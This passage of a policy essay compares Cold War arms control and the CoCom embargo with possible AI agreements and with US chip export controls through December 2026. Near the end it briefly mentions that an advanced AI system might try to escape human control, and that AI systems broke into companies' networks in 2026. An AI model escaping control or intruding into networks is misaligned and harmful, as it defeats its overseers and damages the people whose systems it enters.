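| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Only the two superpowers took part | Satellites and on-site inspections |

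### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for giving it up. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment that no state could veto. The United States would hand over its weapons at the end of the process.

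Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council.

The order of the steps mattered because each side feared the other would stop halfway. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, with nothing comparable from the United States in return. Washington could have collected this information and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards, its ore and the secrecy of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

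On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report of the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council.

A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, after his foreign minister warned that the Americans were attacking the proposal for leaving it out. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials also wanted to keep theirs, because they thought they needed it to defend Western Europe.

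American officials also overestimated their nuclear lead. In 1944, two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. While the United States had a monopoly, the Soviet Union wanted to catch up before accepting any limits, and Washington saw little reason to hurry.

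### Test bans with two states missing

Negotiators had more success when they tried to limit nuclear tests. In March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. Both sides hurried through many tests over the next seven months, then stopped for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, attributes the moratorium's collapse partly to doubts about whether anyone could verify a permanent ban. Domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion also played a part.

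The main technical obstacle to a nuclear test ban was that seismographs could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer, in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, they set the issue aside and agreed to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance.

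France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Beijing called it a fraud that would preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The two countries went on to explode about 60 bombs in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded more than 400 before the treaty, so it ended most of the radioactive fallout. The two holdouts did limited damage because the harm grew roughly with the number of tests. Holdouts from an AI agreement may do more damage, since a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

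### Keeping the bomb from others

During the 1963 talks, President Kennedy asked his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's bomb programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev was not interested, but within five years the superpowers had agreed on a treaty to keep nuclear weapons from almost every other country.

McDonnell traces this treaty to an agreement over West Germany. The United States had been planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with several allies. Moscow objected because the fleet might bring West Germany closer to having its own bomb. Between 1964 and 1966, the two governments agreed to keep existing NATO arrangements but deny West Germany independent control of nuclear weapons. The United States gave up the fleet it had planned with its allies to reach this deal with its main enemy.

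The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a bomb before 1967. They promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire the bomb and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers did not have to accept these inspections, which made the treaty much easier for them to sign.

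India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on stricter rules for sales. This Nuclear Suppliers Group consisted of the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union. Membership depended on nuclear capability, and France took part even though it had not joined the treaty.

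A group limited to democracies would have excluded the Soviet Union, a major nuclear supplier, even though some of the riskiest sales came from democracies. West Germany had just agreed to sell Brazil plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and France was negotiating to sell plutonium plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was usually strict with its customers by the 1970s. The United States worked with it in London while denying it other advanced technology through CoCom.

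Including rivals in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had a drawback that became clearer after China joined in 2004. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and China has used this power to keep India out. A suppliers' group for AI chips that admitted China on the same terms would give Beijing a similar veto.

### The superpowers as partners

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) offers a theory of "superpower collusion" to explain why two rivals would cooperate to keep weapons from their own allies.

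Each superpower at first saw some benefit in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons, since they could help contain the other side. The Soviet Union gave China technical help in the 1950s, and the United States helped Britain. But allies with their own weapons became harder to control. France left NATO's military command in 1966, and China turned against the Soviet Union. After this, both superpowers became more willing to make sacrifices to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

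Neither superpower wanted to restrain its allies alone. If Washington restrained West Germany while Moscow armed its own clients, Washington would lose. A state under pressure from one superpower could also turn to the other for protection. The two superpowers therefore had to act together, often in secret.

Even together, the superpowers could not have coerced every country that was able to build a nuclear bomb. But most governments preferred to go without one as long as their neighbours did too, so the superpowers needed to threaten only a few. When those threats succeeded, they reassured everyone else. Many states could also forgo the bomb because one of the superpowers had promised to defend them (Carnegie Endowment, 2010).

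In 1977, Soviet satellites found signs that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet government told the United States. The Americans confirmed the finding and joined other governments in pressing South Africa, which abandoned the site. Coe and Vaynman examined how the superpowers responded when states failed to join or comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They conclude that the treaty regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today, nine do.

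Historians have challenged parts of this account. In a review in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that trouble with France and China mattered less than Coe and Vaynman suggest. In his view, the main causes were Moscow's fear of a West German bomb and the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American cities, which forced both sides to stabilise Europe. He also cites research showing that a Soviet diplomat said privately that Indian nuclear weapons would cause no serious international tension, and that Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test. Washington was similarly lenient towards Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistan's help.

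In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue that having two superpowers gave reluctant states room to evade pressure, and that American efforts became stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed. This would support a coalition that acts without its rival. But AI has no single dominant power, since China can already supply models to states that the United States refuses.

The two accounts are compatible if collusion worked best where both superpowers felt threatened, as they did by a West German bomb, and worked badly where one of them had a useful client. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, similarly sees arms control in general as partly a way for the two superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. An American-Chinese agreement on AI might have the same purpose, and smaller countries would have reason to resent it.

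Washington and Beijing are still supplying AI to their friends. Chinese companies give away the weights of powerful models, and American ones build data centres for Gulf monarchies. If the theory is right, each government will become more interested in restraint once other people's use of these systems causes it trouble. A terrorist group with a model that could design pathogens would be the clearest shared threat. In the same forum, the reviewer Julia Macdonald asked whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had, a question Coe and Vaynman left open.

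### How China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China spent more than two decades denouncing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a plot by the two superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly. Yet it could have joined at any time as a recognized nuclear-weapon state and kept all its weapons, because it had tested a bomb before the treaty's 1967 cut-off.

China's policy on nuclear non-proliferation changed in stages. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1985. In August 1991, two months after France, it announced that it would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did so in March 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Beijing wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Refusing would have left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty.

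Access to technology continued to influence China's behaviour. Congress had made the 1985 cooperation agreement depend on assurances about Chinese nuclear exports, and American companies could not use it until 1998, after Beijing had promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Washington rewarded a change in conduct without asking China to change its political system.

Both sides of the argument about AI can draw on this history. An important outsider may join late, after the founders have written the rules. But China joined a treaty that accepted its arsenal, and before then it had helped Pakistan build a bomb. China might join an AI regime sooner if the rules accepted it as a frontier developer than if they required it to stay behind. A coalition that waits for China to join has to accept whatever China does in the meantime, which could mean decades of model releases.

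### Why inspections were rare

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sent IAEA inspectors to states without nuclear weapons but exempted the superpowers. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) tries to explain why rivals so seldom agree to inspections of their own forces, even though arms races are expensive for both sides and both could gain from limits. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could prove that it was complying by opening its territory to inspectors.

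One explanation for why rivals struggle to agree on arms control is that inspectors may learn too much. Someone who visits a missile base to look for banned weapons also learns how the base is defended and what else it contains. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage.

Coe and Vaynman express the first test as an inequality. Consider a state that might secretly build a new weapon. Let λ be the chance that its effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The weapon would bring a gain of G and cost k to attempt. The deal creates benefits worth S, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the deal can deter cheating if

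[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, multiplied by the most the cheater can lose. The right side is the expected gain from trying to cheat, minus the cost of the attempt. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the other side must detect at least 44 percent of attempts. If secret work goes faster and λ rises to 0.15, that share rises to 76 percent.

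The second test sets a maximum detection rate. Suppose inspections thorough enough to catch more than 60 percent of attempts to cheat would expose so many secrets that the inspecting side would rather exploit them than keep the deal. The two states in the first example could then agree on any detection rate between 44 and 60 percent, but those in the second could not agree on any rate, even though both would be better off without the arms race.

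If spies and satellites can detect violations well enough on their own, states can make an arms control deal without inspections. If a deal requires inspections, states can agree to them as long as they don't reveal too much. Otherwise, the arms race continues.

### Satellites and missiles

The 1972 agreements included no inspections. In 1964 the United States had proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, but the talks failed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success mainly to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission.

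One agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, which could count launchers but not the warheads on each missile. The freeze therefore didn't limit warheads, so both countries fitted more of them to their missiles, and their totals more than doubled during the decade.

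The two sides could reach agreements while wanting different things. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as motives for negotiating, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. Some officials hoped to make war less likely, while others wanted to hold back the Soviet Union where it was strong. An AI agreement could similarly win support in Washington both from people who want to cooperate with China and from people who want to slow it down, if its terms served both goals.

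Smaller missiles on trucks were harder to count from space because crews could move them at night. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that the proposal would let Soviet inspectors into factories that held secrets about stealth technology and radar, and eventually decided they could not accept it either.

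In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators narrowed the inspections. The United States proposed constant monitoring of one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also concluded that the military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

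The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors visited bases and watched the destruction, and inspections continued until 2001.

This is the best evidence that a one-party state can open sensitive military sites to a democratic rival. But it happened under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. His rise to power, rather than the better inspection plan, might explain the success, and the two are hard to separate because they came at about the same time. Coe and Vaynman measure the danger of inspections largely by what leaders believed about it, and a new leader may simply believe something different.

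The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile that it said was in the banned range. President Trump also complained that China, which was never a party, was free to build such missiles and had built many. The treaty had worked for three decades, but it became less attractive to Washington as China grew more powerful. An American-Chinese agreement on AI could face the same difficulty if a third country reached the frontier.

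### Broken promises

The worst violation of the period was the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and was among its first members when it took effect in 1975, while secretly building a biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

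In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat. The Americans suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the plant, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed any complaint to the Security Council. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

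This case should worry anyone who wants China to sign an AI agreement that nobody can verify. An AI laboratory, like a biological one, can do harmless and dangerous work in the same building. But the Soviet Union would have been no less dangerous outside the convention. The treaty's main harm to other members was false reassurance, which they could have limited by assuming that an unverified promise might be worthless.

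The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty, but it was caught much sooner. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and face outward, so that they would be of little use for guiding a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989, when it agreed to demolish the building.

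Detection worked in the Krasnoyarsk case, but the remedy took six years. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to punish violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. That only partly fits this case. The Reagan administration accused Moscow publicly and repeatedly, and in 1986 it stopped observing the limits of another missile agreement, partly because of Soviet violations, but it kept to the ABM Treaty. An AI regime would need to respond much faster, because a developer could train and copy several dangerous models in six years.

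Democracies have blocked inspections too. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations about certain laboratories and allowed visits and investigations. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. American negotiators said it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. A few weeks later, the New York Times reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

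Washington's objections closely match Coe and Vaynman's theory. The proposed inspections were too weak to reveal a determined cheater but intrusive enough to expose secrets. Most of America's European allies were willing to accept the protocol, so sharing a political system did not produce agreement on inspections.

The theory also implies that inspections can threaten a government's security by exposing more than weapons, a problem that is worse in closed countries. Coe and Vaynman found that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections in the 1990s mainly because they threatened his security. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes, but that office also guarded his life, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as proof that he still had banned weapons. China is far more stable than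 Iraq was, but its AI companies also provide tools for censorship and policing. Beijing might refuse to let foreigners into a laboratory for reasons unrelated to the safety of its models, and Washington might wrongly take the refusal as proof that the models were unsafe.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

The Cold War agreements show that ideological enemies can cooperate. Whether they offer a model for AI depends more on the technology and who controls it than on ideology.

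In the 1940s governments owned the laboratories and the bombs, and could carry out an agreement by ordering their own employees to comply. Private companies now build frontier AI, so an American president who made a promise to China would need a law or a contract to make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep it. McBride and Thierer doubt that developers would give inspectors enough access to check compliance, because the first AI safety institutes had trouble getting early access to models. Access has since become easier, and Britain's institute has tested an Anthropic model's safeguards before release.

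Private ownership might even make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to carry fewer risks at civilian sites than at military ones, because fewer state secrets are nearby. They note that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but kept them away from military bases. Inspectors might visit commercial data centres and avoid those that armies use. This advantage will shrink as governments rely more on commercial models for defence. Excluding military sites would also let a state avoid inspection by moving its most dangerous work to one.

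Civilian use creates another difficulty. Few businesses need highly enriched uranium, so governments could restrict it at little cost to the economy, but hospitals, film studios and weapons designers all use AI chips. O'Keefe conceded that this is the most obvious weakness in his comparison of chips to uranium. Aircraft between the world wars may be a closer parallel. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but never agreed to limit air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and inspections to prevent this would have revealed how weak Britain's defences were.

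AI also advances faster than diplomacy. The 1972 agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, while Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. Nuclear inspections developed over decades, as O'Keefe also noted. The IAEA gained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites only in 1997, after Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme from inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, faster progress raises λ, so AI inspectors would need to detect a larger share of violations. A duty to test each new model would last longer than fixed limits on today's models, which could be obsolete before the agreement took effect.

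AI models are also harder to count than missile silos. A satellite could find a silo in 1972, but a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, so states can estimate how much computing power a rival has. They cannot see from orbit whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and other methods for checking this are still immature. The lesson of the 1972 freeze applies here too, because a limit on the size of data centres would encourage developers to get more out of each chip.

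The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be the value of a lead. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, additional warheads gave it little extra security, so limits were easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which better AI would stop being useful. If a slightly better model helps its owner build a much better one, the leader will not want to stop and its rival will not accept staying behind. McDonnell concludes from his three cases that nuclear cooperation is more likely to last when it leaves the balance between rivals unchanged, leaders think in the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. Three cases cannot prove this, but it fits the historical record well. Applied to AI, it suggests that agreements to keep dangerous models from terrorists, or to warn each other about accidents, are more likely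 to last than limits on general capability.

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make cooperation on AI easier. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an advanced AI system might try to escape human control and cause a disaster in the country that built it, which gives each government its own reason for caution. Zaidi and Dafoe also argued in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other and have more compatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union did. Trade disputes and export controls have since weakened that argument, but American and Chinese researchers still read each other's papers and test each other's published models.

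During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to a nuclear war that neither wanted. Within ten months their governments had set up a hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. AI has had no comparable crisis. AI systems that broke into companies' networks in 2026 alarmed many governments, but neither the United States nor China signed the declarations that followed.

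Fear alone is not enough, though. The Baruch Plan failed the year after Hiroshima, while the 1958 test moratorium began four years before the Cuban crisis. An AI disaster could also worsen relations if each country blamed the other. The response to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is a more hopeful precedent. The Soviet Union at first hid the accident from its neighbours, but five months later IAEA members adopted a convention requiring states to warn others of nuclear accidents that might affect them. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it.

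## Denying chips to outsiders: the Cold War embargo and today's export controls

The United States negotiated with Moscow over nuclear weapons while using CoCom to keep advanced technology out of the Soviet bloc. The American controls on AI chips that began in October 2022 apply a similar approach to China. The coalitions that O'Keefe and Amodei proposed would both rely on such controls.

### Who makes AI chips

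An AI developer needs researchers, data, electricity and chips. Researchers can change employers and publish what they know, and anyone can copy data, but an advanced chip is a physical object that very few factories can make. Developers also have to keep buying chips, because each new generation does more work for the same money and electricity. A country that loses access therefore falls further behind every year.

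Companies in five places dominate the most difficult stages of production:

| Stage | Leading firms | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon for older types | Netherlands; Japan |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
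| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and no Chinese company has been able to buy one. High-bandwidth memory is fast stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Without it, a powerful AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

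A country that is the only supplier at some stage of chip production can cut China off by itself, as the Netherlands could with EUV machines. If two countries compete, a ban by one may send its customers to the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives this as a reason Congress has pressed for coordination with allies.

Under the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, Washington can also apply its export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes the analyst Emily Kilcrease as saying that virtually no chip can be made without some American machine or design software.

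All five places are democracies, so a coalition of democracies could include every one of them. But most democracies have no important part of the supply chain to withhold. A group that wanted only to control chips would choose its members by what they could withhold, whether or not they were democracies.

### CoCom

CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, such as computers and metalworking machines, that none of them would sell to communist countries. They decided by consensus and enforced the decisions through their own laws, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom was an informal "gentlemen's agreement" because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

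The consensus rule let any member block both the addition of a product to the lists and an ally's sale of a product already on them. Members could ask for exceptions, and by the détente of the 1970s these ran into the thousands each year. One exception let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

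Membership in CoCom, the group that coordinated the Cold War embargo, depended on alliance with the United States. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) lists 17 members by the end of the 1980s, including Portugal, Greece and Turkey. All three were dictatorships for part of the Cold War. Colonels ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974, and generals ruled Turkey in the early 1980s. Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral democracies, did not join but made side deals with Washington.

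CoCom's treatment of China followed the same logic. During the Korean War, members restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union. They ended this "China differential" in 1957, but brought back a narrower version in 1969 to slow China's nuclear weapons programme. It covered 42 kinds of goods, and by March 1975 only computers remained on the list. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, members agreed in 1980 on a "China tilt", which let China buy technology they denied to Moscow. In 1982, Japan and the United States agreed to sell China computers that Gong describes as powerful enough to help with nuclear development.

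CoCom continued to give China preferential treatment. In 1985 it approved faster handling of exceptions for China, according to the US National Academies. FCO (1992), a British Foreign Office paper, records that China still received special treatment under a "Green Line" three years after the killings around Tiananmen Square. China was a one-party state throughout, but its value as a partner against the Soviet Union and as a customer had changed. Gong shows that competition for Chinese orders among Japan, Britain, France and West Germany weakened the controls.

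In the best-known breach, two companies from member states, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused the Soviet buyers until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000, when the corporation's annual revenue was $17 billion (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*). Investigators also found that Kongsberg had worked with machine-tool companies in France, Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment.

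Washington also struggled to make its allies comply with its restrictions. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to fulfil their contracts anyway, and Washington lifted the ban in November 1982.

### What CoCom achieved

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Both estimates came from a department that wanted strict controls, and neither separates the effect of the embargo from other causes. Even the low end of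 Mountain's range, two years, would equal the top of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter chip controls can secure.

ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom basically worked. Lind and Mastanduno are more sceptical. The Soviet Union obtained much of what it wanted through theft, front companies and willing sellers, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working on this. But Soviet factories struggled to use what the agents brought home, because managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. One group of plant managers made British suppliers rewrite their instructions to specify how many times to turn a valve and in which direction.

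China does not have this weakness. Its companies have absorbed foreign technology and then overtaken the original producers in several industries, and they now supply about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports. An embargo that leaked as badly as CoCom did would probably delay China less than it delayed the Soviet bloc.

### A successor that admitted Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has 42 participants, including Russia, India and South Africa but not China. Participants keep a common list of sensitive goods and exchange information about exports, but each decides what to sell and to whom. EUV machines are on the list, but no participant has to withhold them from any particular country. Lind and Mastanduno write that as relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the list, kept selling sensitive goods to unstable places, and used the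 shared information for intelligence.

Wassenaar, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, shows the risk of letting a rival join a body that decides by consensus. But Russia's membership only partly explains Wassenaar's weakness. Members gave up CoCom's veto over one another's sales at the start, when Moscow was on better terms with the West and they had no common enemy. Whether a regime can include a rival also depends on its purpose. Russia could not sensibly join an embargo against itself, but China could join a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons.

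### American controls since 2022

The October 2022 rules barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth. The United States restricted those chips too in October 2023, and added licence requirements for 43 more countries to discourage resale. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking machine. The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025.

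Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own limits on chipmaking machines in 2023. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress". CoCom's decisions had applied to every member at once, but this time Washington acted first and then negotiated with each ally separately, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile DUV machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the rules still differ, since ASML and Tokyo Electron may service their machines in advanced Chinese factories but American toolmakers may not.

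Allies have more to lose from an embargo than they did in the Cold War. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, but China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other critical minerals, and has cut off exports of them in retaliation. Washington has protected some allied companies by letting TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their own factories in China with restricted equipment below the most advanced level. These exemptions kept the allies cooperating but loosened the embargo.

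The United States has also threatened them. In December 2024 it claimed authority over some foreign chipmaking machines if they contained even one American chip, though it initially exempted Dutch and Japanese suppliers whose governments promised similar controls. Companies can avoid such claims by designing their products without American parts. Lind and Mastanduno point to satellites, where comparable restrictions helped reduce American firms' share of the world market from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

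### The H200 offer

The Trump administration has changed course several times. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. By August it had allowed those sales again, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is much stronger than the H20 but a generation behind the Blackwell series.

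Under the formal policy that followed in January 2026, officials would review each application instead of refusing by default, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A third party in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country on their way to China. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States.

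Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held back most of the chips. The first deliveries reached the mainland in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each received around 10,000, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending in October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

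This is a problem for anyone who hopes to trade chips for good conduct. Beijing turned down most of the offer even though it came with no conditions about AI safety. It apparently would rather have Chinese companies short of compute now than still dependent on an American supplier later.

The companies themselves plainly wanted the chips. The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs* reports that by late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. It also relays reports that Beijing would allow limited purchases for training models but wanted companies to run the trained models on Chinese chips. A steady supply of better chips might therefore be more tempting, but after the reversals over the H20, Beijing has good reason to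 doubt any American promise to provide one.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. American officials had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a new rule that reverses much of that position for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule is dated 15 November (BIS, 2026).

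The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China, or in another listed country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already have the chips also need permission to start renting them to such customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must therefore find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them.

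The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a higher risk that chips will be diverted. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had signed the founding agreement of China's new AI organisation in July. Washington needs help from such countries to stop chips being resold or rented out on a large scale, so even a coalition that makes all the best chips cannot enforce its controls alone.

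### Three bills in Congress

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has not yet voted on this one.

| Measure | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
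|---|---|---|
| H200 policy | Allows H200 sales to China case by case | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Remote-access rule | Requires licences when data centres abroad provide Chinese companies with large amounts of compute | Interim rule in effect; comments close in January 2027 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access | Attached to the defence bill, not yet law |
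| Chip Security Act | Would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Attached to the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Would restrict more chipmaking machines and press allies to do the same | Attached to the defence bill, not yet law |

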